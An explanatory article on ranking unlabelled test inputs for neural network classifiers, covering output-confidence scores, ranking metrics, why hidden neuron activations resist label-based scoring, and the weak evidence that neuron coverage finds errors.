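# Why hidden neuron activations are hard to use for ranking test inputs, and how methods tie them to a network's output

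## What is test input ranking, and why look inside the network to do it?

Test input ranking means ordering unlabelled inputs to a neural network so that a human labeller first sees the ones the network gets wrong. Software engineers also call it test input prioritisation. It is used to test classifiers, which are networks that assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan, or "sport" or "politics" for a news story. To check a classifier's answer, a tester needs the true label, which in most cases only a person can supply.

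Test inputs are plentiful, but labelling them is expensive. A deployed system records new inputs all the time, and *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes this stream of unlabelled data as a setting where ranking is especially useful. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a program could supply the right answers, nobody would need the network. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) puts the labelling of ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures, at about nine years of work by more than 49,000 people. In medical diagnosis, the labeller has to be a specialist. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that several annotators typically check each label.

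A good order saves much of this work. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an image classifier on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories, and the classifier got 1,196 wrong. When the photographs were labelled in order of a score called DeepGini, the first 23.5% contained 945 of those errors (79%). Labelling the same number at random would have found about 281. The paper also gives a rule for when to stop. If a label costs $1 and finding an error is worth $20, labelling no longer pays once fewer than one label in twenty reveals an error.

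Researchers in this field call a test input a "fault" when the network's predicted label differs from the true label. The term refers only to this mismatch, not to a defect inside the network. Ranking is also a different task from estimating a network's accuracy, which the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists separately. A tester who treated the top of a ranking as a representative sample would greatly overestimate the network's error rate. Of the photographs that Shen and colleagues labelled, 40% were faults, compared with 12% of the whole set.

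### From input to probabilities

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons, and the last hidden layer is the one that feeds the output layer. Training sets the weights from labelled examples, so no programmer decides what a hidden neuron responds to.

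A very small network shows the whole path. It takes two measurements from a photograph, x₁ and x₂, has two hidden neurons, A and B, and chooses between "cat", "dog" and "horse". Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the two hidden neurons compute:

- A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2
- B = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 1

The final layer turns these two activations into one score per label:

- cat: 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9
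- dog: 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4
- horse: −0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0

A last step, the softmax function, converts the scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here the exponentials are 2.46, 1.49 and 1.00, their sum is 4.95, and the probabilities are about 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for horse. The network therefore predicts "cat". Each of the three output numbers is label-specific, meaning that it represents support for one named label.

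### Scores computed from the output

That meaning makes the output easy to use for ranking. A prediction is more likely to be wrong when the probabilities are spread over several labels than when they are concentrated on one. Three common scores are based on this idea.

DeepGini, from Feng and colleagues, is 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the output probability of label i. It equals the chance that two labels drawn at random from the output probabilities would differ. The score is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally probable. Maximum probability is the largest output value, and the margin is the largest value minus the second largest. A low value of either signals risk.

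| Output probabilities | DeepGini | Maximum probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.185 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.985 |

All three scores put these inputs in the same order, with the top row first, but they can disagree on others. Between (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the margin ranks the first as riskier, while DeepGini and maximum probability rank the second as riskier. The difference hardly matters in practice. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues measured ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 77.16 for DeepGini, 77.14 for maximum probability and 77.18 for the margin.

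Suppose the prediction in the bottom row is wrong. All these scores put it at the back of the queue, so a tester with a limited budget will not get to it. A wrong prediction with a high probability is called a high-confidence error. The softmax function easily produces high probabilities because the exponential grows so fast. In a network with three labels, a label whose pre-softmax score is 2.9 above both others gets a probability of 0.9, and a lead of 5.3 gives 0.99. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average top probability was 91%.

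### Measuring a ranking

To compare rankings, researchers use a labelled test set, hide the labels from the ranking method, and then check where the faults appear in each ranking. For example, the faults in a ranking of ten inputs might be at positions 1, 3 and 10.

The fault detection rate is the share of the selected inputs that the network gets wrong. Two of the first five inputs are faults, so a tester who labels those five gets a rate of 40%. Labelling five at random would give 30% on average. The rate depends on where the tester stops and doesn't account for inputs ranked below that point.

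APFD, the average percentage of fault detection, covers the whole ranking. For n inputs and m faults at positions t₁ to tₘ,

APFD = 1 − (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

In the example the positions add up to 14, so APFD = 1 − 14/30 + 1/20 = 0.58. A random order averages 0.5. The fault at position 10 lowers the score most. If it had come second, with the others at 1 and 3, the score would have been 0.85, the highest possible for this set. The maximum is 1 − m/(2n), so it falls as the network makes more errors.

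AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fault gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. The example has three faults and seven correct answers, which make 21 pairs of one fault and one correct answer. The fault at position 1 ranks ahead of all seven correct answers, the one at position 3 ahead of six, and the one at position 10 ahead of none. AUROC is therefore 13/21, or 0.62.

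If we rescale APFD so that the worst possible order (0.15 here) scores 0 and the best (0.85) scores 1, it equals AUROC, because both depend only on the sum of the faults' positions. Here, 0.58 becomes 0.62. Feng and colleagues report this rescaled APFD, Li and colleagues give the plain formula, and Byun and colleagues divide the area under the fault-finding curve by the area for a perfect order. Figures from these papers are therefore not directly comparable.

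None of these measures tests whether the probabilities are accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that networks were overconfident when wrong, with an average top probability of 86% on handwritten digits and 80% on CIFAR-10. Ranking by that probability still reached an AUROC of 97% and 93%, because right answers tended to have even higher probabilities. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of programs that judge the sentiment of a text towards a named person or organisation, also distinguishes accurate confidence from a good ranking. On one of its datasets, the least confident tenth of predictions had an error rate of 42%, against 13% overall. General overconfidence therefore does limited harm to a ranking, which suffers when wrong answers have probabilities as high as those of right ones.

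### Why testers turn to hidden activations

Output scores take little compute, and Weiss and Tonella found that they outperform the older methods that use internal values. The first reason to look inside the network is that output scores miss some errors. In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that these errors may be more troublesome than the ones output scores catch, since many applications rely on high-confidence decisions.

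The number of confident errors varies a good deal between tasks. In Shen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, labelling the first 56% of the ranking uncovered 98.8% of the 1,196 faults, leaving only about 14 among the most confident 44% of photographs. Confidence was less useful on other tasks. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) tests malware classifiers month by month. On one test set, no confidence score placed more than a third of a month's errors, on average, among its 400 most uncertain samples, and some methods were most often wrong where they were most confident. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models that write code. On the MBPP+ programming problems, 71.2% of the programs from the model OpenCoder were correct, compared with 67.4% of the quarter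 with the highest confidence, so a tester who trusted confidence there would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it.

Ranking by output scores also wastes labels at the front of the list. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* that unsure but correct predictions move there and use up the budget. Their method compares the output probabilities of copies of the network saved at different points in training, so it does not need hidden activations. Most other methods do use them, because very different patterns of activation can produce the same output probabilities, and some of those patterns might be typical of mistakes. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested, for example, has 4,096 values in the hidden layer they used and only ten output probabilities. Li and colleagues similarly call low-dimensional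 probability vectors relatively uninformative about whether an input is misclassified.

Testers also want to know what went wrong. An output score gives a developer a list of suspicious inputs and, once the labels arrive, shows which classes the network confuses, such as cats taken for dogs, but it does not point to any part of the network. In *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023) argue that developers often need the root cause to repair a network, and they give backdoors as an example. An attacker plants a backdoor by training the network to give a chosen answer to inputs that contain a certain pattern, and particular hidden neurons may then respond to that pattern. Because the network can give the attacker's answer with high probability, Huang and colleagues use backdoors to support both reasons for looking inside. However,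 they built their test sets from images with milder changes, such as rotation and blur, so their results do not show that the method finds backdoors.

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, consider it an advantage that DeepGini doesn't require testers to understand or record anything inside the network, because this makes the method simpler to use and keeps sensitive details of the model private.

Huang and colleagues considered applying an output score such as DeepGini one layer earlier, but they report that this proved impractical. They explain that existing ranking methods use the confidence that the final layer gives for each label, and internal neurons "do not carry this semantic information". In the small network above, the output 0.5 is the probability of "cat", but neuron A's activation of 2 does not correspond to "cat", "dog" or "horse". Huang and colleagues therefore scored each input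 by how much the hidden activations change when the input is slightly altered.

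## Why can a hidden value not be scored the way an output probability is?

DeepGini's score relies on four properties of output probabilities that hidden activations lack: a fixed label, a common scale, a fixed total and a known direction. A tester could still apply the formula to hidden activations and sort the inputs by the result, but without these properties the order would mean little.

An output's label comes from training. For each training picture, the training procedure compares the output for "cat" with the true answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It has no true answer for a hidden neuron's value, so it adjusts that neuron's weights only according to their effect on the output.

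Output probabilities also share a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.3 for "dog" is as much support as 0.3 for "horse". The hidden neurons in the small network use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has no upper limit. An activation of 2 might be the highest value one neuron ever reaches and an unusually low value for another.

The output probabilities add up to 1, so a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others, and an even spread is a sign of doubt. The two hidden activations in the example add up to 3, and the total would be different for another photograph. A tester can divide each activation by the sum so that the total is 1, but the neurons still do not represent competing answers. A neuron that responds to fur and one that responds to whiskers may both be highly active for a clear picture of a cat, and a Gini score would wrongly count their similar activations as a sign of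 doubt.

A higher output for "cat" always means more support for "cat", whereas the direction of a hidden neuron's effect depends on its outgoing weights. Neuron A has a weight of 0.5 to cat, 0.1 to dog and −0.2 to horse. If its activation rises from 2 to 3 while neuron B stays at 1, the probability of cat rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and that of horse falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Dog also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25, even though its weight is positive, because the score for cat rises more.

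The label scores just before the softmax fall between hidden values and output probabilities. Each score belongs to a label, but the scores have no fixed total. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) point out in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### The rescaling test

This example shows how the missing scale can distort a ranking. Suppose photograph P gives the hidden values A = 1 and B = 1, and photograph Q gives A = 1 and B = 3. (In the small network, the measurements (2/3, 4/3) and (4/3, 2/3) produce these values.) Applying the Gini formula requires first dividing each value by the sum for its photograph. P becomes (0.5, 0.5) and scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Q becomes (0.25, 0.75) and scores 1 − (0.0625 + 0.5625) = 0.375. P therefore ranks first.

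We can multiply neuron A's incoming weights and its constant by 10, so that it computes max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10), and divide its outgoing weights by 10, which makes them 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02. Neuron A's activation is now ten times as large for every input, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. For P, the score for cat was 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, and it is now 0.05 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. The same cancellation happens for every label and every input, so the original and rescaled networks always give the same probabilities.

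| | Original network | Neuron A rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values for P | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Hidden values for Q | (1, 3) | (10, 3) |
| Gini score of P's hidden values | 0.5 | 0.165 |
| Gini score of Q's hidden values | 0.375 | 0.355 |
| Ranked first by hidden values | P | Q |
| DeepGini on the output, P and Q | 0.664 and 0.635 | 0.664 and 0.635 |
| Ranked first by output | P | P |

The hidden ranking has reversed although the network behaves exactly as before. The factor here was 10, but any factor above √3 (about 1.73) reverses this pair. Ranking by the margin, which is the gap between the two hidden values, has the same problem. The gap is 0 for P and 2 for Q in the original network, but 9 for P and 7 for Q in the rescaled one, so the riskier input again changes from P to Q.

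We can therefore apply a rescaling test to any score that uses hidden values, by multiplying a neuron's value by a constant, dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, and checking whether the ranking changes. If it does, the score depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units.

The cancellation is exact only for certain activation functions. For ReLU, max(0, cz) equals c × max(0, z) for every positive constant c, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the resulting rule for neurons in any hidden layer, each of which can have its own constant. Leaky ReLU, a variant that lets a fraction of each negative value through, has the same property. Zhao and colleagues explain that tanh, whose values stay between −1 and 1, allows only a change of sign. A change of sign still undermines the idea of a known direction, because a network in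 which a neuron is high for cats has a counterpart with identical outputs in which that neuron is low for cats.

According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), three smooth functions (GELU, SiLU and the logistic function) allow no rescaling. But hidden values can still be rescaled in the "gated" layers of many language models, where each hidden value is the product of two numbers, only one of which has passed through a function such as SiLU. Multiplying the other number by any nonzero constant and dividing the outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged.

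### Can a tester repair the scale?

One remedy is to divide each neuron's activation by its own average over a set of inputs. Rescaling a neuron multiplies both values by the same constant, which cancels in the division. In the example, the averages over P and Q are 1 for neuron A and 2 for neuron B. P becomes (1, 0.5) and scores 0.44, while Q becomes (1, 1.5) and scores 0.48. Q therefore ranks first regardless of how each neuron is scaled.

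This score passes the rescaling test, but it gives every neuron equal importance, including neurons that have no effect on the answer. Suppose the network had a third hidden neuron whose outgoing weights were all zero, with an activation of 8 for P and 0 for Q. Its average is 4, so P becomes (1, 0.5, 2) and scores 0.57, which now ranks it above Q, whose score is still 0.48.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study a broad class of weight changes that leave the function of a network with one hidden layer intact. They prove that these changes affect the hidden activations only by scaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons whose effects cancel out or never reach the output. The more spare neurons a network has, the more its activations can vary without changing what it computes.

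People don't usually rescale a trained network by hand, and training can favour some scales over others. Developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In the small network, the squares of neuron A's weights and constant add up to 3.3 before the rescaling and about 300 after it, so weight decay would favour the original. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest sum makes the weight of each hidden feature match its contribution to the network's function. Raw activations in such a network would be more informative about the output than the example suggests. But a real training run may not reach that minimum, the result covers only a single hidden layer, and a sensible scale still does not give a neuron a label.

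### Neuron 17 is only a position

Hidden neurons have no fixed order either. If neurons A and B swap places along with their weights, the final layer adds up the same products in a different order and gives the same output. This works for any activation function, provided that all neurons in the layer use the same one. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of d neurons has d! possible orders. Ten neurons have 3,628,800. For the layer of 4,096 values in the CIFAR-10 classifier that Chen and colleagues tested, the count has about 13,000 digits. The outputs do have a fixed order because each position stands for a class, so swapping the cat and dog outputs would change the network's predictions.

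Reordering the values does not change a Gini score, but it does affect methods that single out particular neurons. Training usually starts from random weights, so if a developer trains a network twice, neuron 17 in the first copy may not correspond to neuron 17 in the second. A list of neurons that tend to be active during errors is therefore not useful after retraining unless someone can match the old neurons to the new ones.

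A hidden neuron in one network may have no match in another network trained on the same task. Theiss and colleagues studied networks with two hidden ReLU neurons that learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different random starts led to six solutions in two families. They used each solution's hidden activations to measure how similar the inputs were to one another, and the results for one family were almost uncorrelated with those for the other. With extra neurons, they could produce equally large differences between networks that computed exactly the same function.

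Larger networks do share some features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons that respond to curves in four different image classifiers. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence weaker for the stronger idea that separately trained networks converge on the same internal representations, and note that recent studies found it fragile.

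### One neuron can respond to several unrelated things

A tester who works with a single trained network can ignore the matching problem. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, the tester could relate that thing to the labels. Some neurons do respond this way. In InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to dog heads from any angle.

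They also describe a neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared a subtle property, they used images generated to activate the neuron strongly. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared element that could explain all three. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A high activation can come from a cat or a car, so the number alone is not evidence for either.

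A possible explanation comes from the same network, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more things than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) develops the idea using features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. It treats each feature as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations across a layer.

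For example, suppose two neurons represent three features, with a cat face producing the activations (1, 0), a car front (0, 1) and feathers (0.7, 0.7). A later layer can distinguish the features by using both values, but the first neuron alone is ambiguous, since 0.7 could mean feathers or a faint cat face. A picture with both a cat and a car gives (1, 1), which looks like a strong signal for feathers, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

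As Barez and colleagues emphasise, superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own. The cause matters less to a tester than the fact that a single activation can have several explanations.

### Are single neurons the right thing to look at?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues cast doubt on the special status of individual neurons. They took a hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits and found the images that activated a given neuron most. These images had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom. The researchers then replaced the neuron with a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, and picked the images with the highest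 values. These looked just as coherent. One random direction, for instance, favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. The same thing happened with AlexNet, a classifier of ImageNet photographs. The researchers concluded that the layer as a whole, rather than the individual neuron, contains most of the meaning.

The test was weak because it relied on visual inspection of the few images with the highest values. Similar images tend to have similar activations throughout a layer, so the top images for almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Later work supports a more moderate conclusion. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) searched for meaningful directions instead of drawing them at random, and found that these directions picked out more coherent groups of images than single neurons did.

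Recent studies of language models report more favourable results for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely. This set was as small as one built from the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.

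However, Arora and colleagues chose these neurons by measuring how much each one's activation changed between paired sentences and multiplying that change by an estimate of the neuron's effect on the output, rather than by using raw activations. Rescaling a neuron leaves this product unchanged, because a tenfold rise in the activation comes with a tenfold drop in the effect. Values taken directly after the activation function also gave sets about 100 times smaller than values taken after the next set of weights had mixed the neurons together.

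Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, add that a neuron's clarity depends on how active it is. At their highest activations, neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to link to a single meaning as learned features were, but they did noticeably worse when the sample covered the whole range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also had to treat each neuron in the model's gated layers as two features, because positive and negative activations respond to different patterns in the input. A formula that adds up all the activations in a layer includes many moderate values, which are the hardest to interpret.

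### Label information is present but unlabelled

Hidden layers contain information about labels, though the remark by Huang and colleagues that internal neurons lack the meaning of output values is easy to misread as denying this. The final layer computes the label scores only from the last hidden layer, so the information that decides between cat, dog and horse must already be there. Researchers can often recover labels from earlier layers too, by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations. Inputs of the same class also tend to lie close together in the last hidden layer.

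The remark is true of individual neurons, because training doesn't assign them labels. A neuron may happen to respond mostly to one class, as the dog-head neuron does, but someone has to discover this by experiment.

A neuron's contribution to the answer also depends on the weights that connect it to later layers. Suppose we swap the weights leading to cat with those leading to horse in the small network. The hidden activations for the original photograph are still 2 and 1, but the network now gives horse a probability of 0.5 and cat only 0.2. If the photograph shows a cat, the first network is right and the second is wrong. A formula that uses only hidden activations gives every input the same score in both networks, so it ranks the inputs identically and cannot be a good guide to the errors of both.

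In a deep network, several layers of weights may lie between a neuron and the output, which makes the connection harder to trace. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier internal scores performed poorly. Those scores used the values of hidden neurons but not how much the neurons contributed to the prediction.

### Knowing what a neuron detects is not enough

Even if a developer knew what every neuron detects, a neuron's activation would not measure whether the prediction matches the true label. Suppose one neuron detects wheels and is highly active for a photograph. If the network predicts "car", the wheels support the prediction. If it predicts "horse", the prediction may be wrong, or the horse may be pulling a cart. Ranking photographs by this neuron's activation would put vehicles at the top, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

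Comparing the neuron with the prediction helps when the two disagree, but they may agree in a high-confidence error. If the wheel neuron also responds to round tables, the network can assign a high probability to "car" for a picture of a table, and its activations may not conflict with that answer. Chen and colleagues found evidence of this overlap when they removed features one at a time from classifiers of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The features that contributed most to confident right answers also strongly influenced confident wrong ones.

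They also found that some features contributed very little to confident right answers but could still have a large effect on confident wrong ones. A ranking method could use this difference, but it would need the label the network predicted and a record of which neurons normally support that label.

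## What happens when activations are counted without regard to labels?

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates. It avoids the problem of connecting hidden neurons to labels because the tester records only which neurons each input activates, or how strongly.

Counting activated neurons is an idea adapted from code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. Low coverage is a warning, because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs. But code coverage is of little use for a neural network, whose code performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that in most of the systems it tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. The paper therefore proposed counting activated neurons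 instead of lines run.

One example is a classifier that distinguishes faces from cars. One of its neurons detects noses and another detects red things. If the network mistakes a face with a red nose, such as a clown's, for a car, ordinary test photographs will probably not reveal the error because few of them show such faces.

### How to count covered neurons

Activation coverage, the original measure, counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test set:

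activation coverage = (neurons that exceed t for some input) / (all neurons)

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) added finer measures. For most of them, the tester runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest activation. One of these measures, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and gives the share of sections, across all neurons, that the test inputs reach. Suppose a neuron's activations on the training data run from 0 to 4, and k is 4. Test inputs with activations of 0.5, 0.7 and 3.2 reach two of the four sections, so the neuron's coverage is 50%.

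Each neuron has two regions outside the range of its activations on the training data, one above the range and one below it. Boundary coverage is the share of these regions, across all neurons, that the test inputs reach. A ReLU neuron whose lowest training value is 0 can never go below its range, so it can reach only the upper region. Strong activation coverage counts only the upper regions.

Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.

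### From coverage to a ranking

Each of these measures describes a set of inputs, so a tester needs a further step to rank individual inputs. Feng and colleagues describe two methods for this from ordinary software testing. The table shows the activations of five hidden neurons for four photographs, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Photograph | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 | Neurons above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
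| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Total coverage sorts the photographs by the number of neurons each one activates, which gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

Additional coverage is a greedy method that picks the photograph activating the most neurons not yet covered. It also starts with photograph 1, which covers N1 to N4. Photograph 2 would add no new neurons, but photograph 3 adds N5, so it comes second. All five neurons are now covered, so the method ranks the remaining photographs by total coverage. The final order is 1, 3, 2, 4.

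Both methods have problems on real networks. Total coverage cannot rank inputs by top-k coverage, because every input has exactly k top neurons in each layer. The same problem arises with k-multisection coverage, because almost every input falls in one section of each neuron's range.

Additional coverage can tell these inputs apart, but it usually runs out of neurons to cover. Feng and colleagues ranked the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for a small network called LeNet-5. The method needed only 22 images to reach the maximum activation coverage at a threshold of 0.75, and 86 to reach the maximum top-1 coverage. With 1,000 sections per neuron, k-multisection coverage kept rising until the method had picked 8,814 images. After each choice, the method has to recount the uncovered sections for every remaining image, and the ranking took almost nine and a half hours,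 compared with less than half a second for DeepGini.

### Does higher coverage mean more errors?

The early evidence came from adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a network fail. Ma and colleagues added 10,000 of them to the 10,000 original MNIST test images and measured coverage again. With one attack on the network LeNet-4, strong activation coverage rose from 13.5% to 27.7%, and k-multisection coverage with 10,000 sections rose from 39.7% to 52.3%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects. But adding inputs can never lower these measures, and the combined set was twice as large as the original, so some of the rise may come from its size.

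Yan and colleagues (2020) compared test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial images. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, the measures based on neuron activations did not rise with the share of errors.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for the early results. They argue that adversarial images exist in nearly every part of the space that coverage measures divide up, so a search for such images finds errors whether or not it tries to increase coverage. Natural images are sparse in that space, and misclassified ones are rarer still, so reaching a new part of it seldom means finding an error. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that Li, Ma and colleagues' experiments with natural inputs showed no correlation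 between a test set's coverage and its number of misclassified inputs.

Li, Ma and colleagues called their experiments preliminary, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes the result. However, its evidence comes from a different measure, which compares the combinations of values present in two datasets, and the paper accepts that the criticism may be true of DeepGauge. It therefore offers little support for neuron coverage.

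In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a larger experiment on the effect of deliberately raising coverage. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard attacks, adding a term to each attack that rewards more even activations within a layer, which tends to raise coverage. This gave them 2,095 test sets for eight networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer a car. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they measured the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

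The negative correlations do not prove that activating more neurons prevents errors. The attack had to optimize for two goals at once, and its average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at the strongest setting. The experiment also created new inputs, whereas a tester ranks existing ones.

Feng and colleagues compared ranking methods on MNIST with LeNet-5. On the rescaled APFD, where a random order averages 0.5, DeepGini scored 0.984, additional k-multisection coverage scored 0.599, and the number of neurons above 0.75 scored only 0.385. The last score suggests that images that activated many neurons were, if anything, less likely to be faults.

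Top-k coverage scored 0.023, close to the worst possible score, but this result depends mostly on how the program ordered tied images. The greedy method reached maximum coverage after choosing fewer than 100 images, which left the other 9,900 or so tied. Ties probably also explain why most of the boundary and strong activation settings scored almost exactly the same, at about 0.638. These results are good evidence that coverage leaves most images unranked, but weak evidence that it ranks them worse than chance.

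Huang and colleagues included random choice in their comparison. When activation coverage selected 5% of the MNIST images for the network LeNet-1, 22.6% of those selected were faults, compared with 21.3% for random choice. Across all eight combinations of dataset and network, both methods averaged about 25%. k-multisection coverage averaged 26.7%, but its results varied widely, and a tester with no labels would not know whether to expect a high or low rate. It reached 42.2% on MNIST with LeNet-1, about twice the random rate, but only 16.4% on CIFAR-10 with the network VGG-16, where random choice reached 30.9%.

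### Why reaching a neuron does not reveal an error

Running a line of a program that contains a bug can expose the bug, but activating a neuron does not show whether a prediction is right, because the same neuron takes part in both right and wrong predictions. Photograph 4 in the table activates only N2. The network may classify it correctly because N2 is the one neuron that matters, or wrongly because N2 has responded to something irrelevant. Coverage ranks the photograph last in both cases.

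The ranking also depends on the activation threshold. If the tester lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25, photograph 4 activates all five neurons and moves from last place to first under total coverage. The threshold also strongly affects coverage in real networks. On the original test images that Harel-Canada and colleagues used, average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

Activation coverage also fails the rescaling test. Doubling the activations of N4 and N5 and halving their outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged, but photograph 4 now has three neurons above 0.5 and ranks above photograph 3, which still has two. Harel-Canada and colleagues' formula first scales the values in each layer to run from 0 to 1, but this does not help, because the scale of one neuron's activations then affects the scaled values of all the others in its layer. In the example, photograph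 4 would move from last place to first, and photograph 1 from first to last.

k-multisection and boundary coverage pass the test, because each neuron's limits grow along with its activations. Yet k-multisection coverage was barely better than random choice on average in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Fixing the scale is therefore not enough while the method ignores how neurons affect the prediction. Some later methods count only the neurons that matter for the output.

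### Was coverage meant to measure variety instead?

Defenders of coverage can reply that it was meant to show whether a test set is varied and complete, not to rank single inputs. Pei and colleagues warn that high coverage alone may not produce many errors. Their system looks for inputs on which several similar networks disagree, and uses coverage to avoid finding the same underlying problem repeatedly.

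This is a fair objection to judging coverage by APFD alone. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) similarly argues that counting wrong predictions is misleading because many of them share a cause. A method that finds ten errors with ten different causes might be more useful than one that finds fifty errors with the same cause.

The survey describes experiments that give some support to the link with variety. Activation and k-multisection coverage rose as test sets of equal size included more classes, especially when the number of classes was small. But a tester who wants many classes could more easily count the labels the network predicts, which requires no access to hidden neurons.

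Finding varied errors is a harder test. Huang and colleagues defined an error's type by its true and predicted labels, so a cat taken for a dog is a different type from a dog taken for a cat. Ten classes give 90 possible types. They measured how quickly each method found new types as the selection grew from 1% to 20% of the images. Activation coverage did worse than random choice on all eight combinations of dataset and network, and k-multisection coverage did worse on six. These types are only a rough guide to causes, since two cats may look like dogs for different reasons, but if coverage produced varied errors, it should at least have matched random choice.

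Increasing coverage can even reduce the variety of a network's predictions. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes predictions towards those classes. In one experiment, they altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to increase coverage. The network then predicted "8" for 45% of the altered images.

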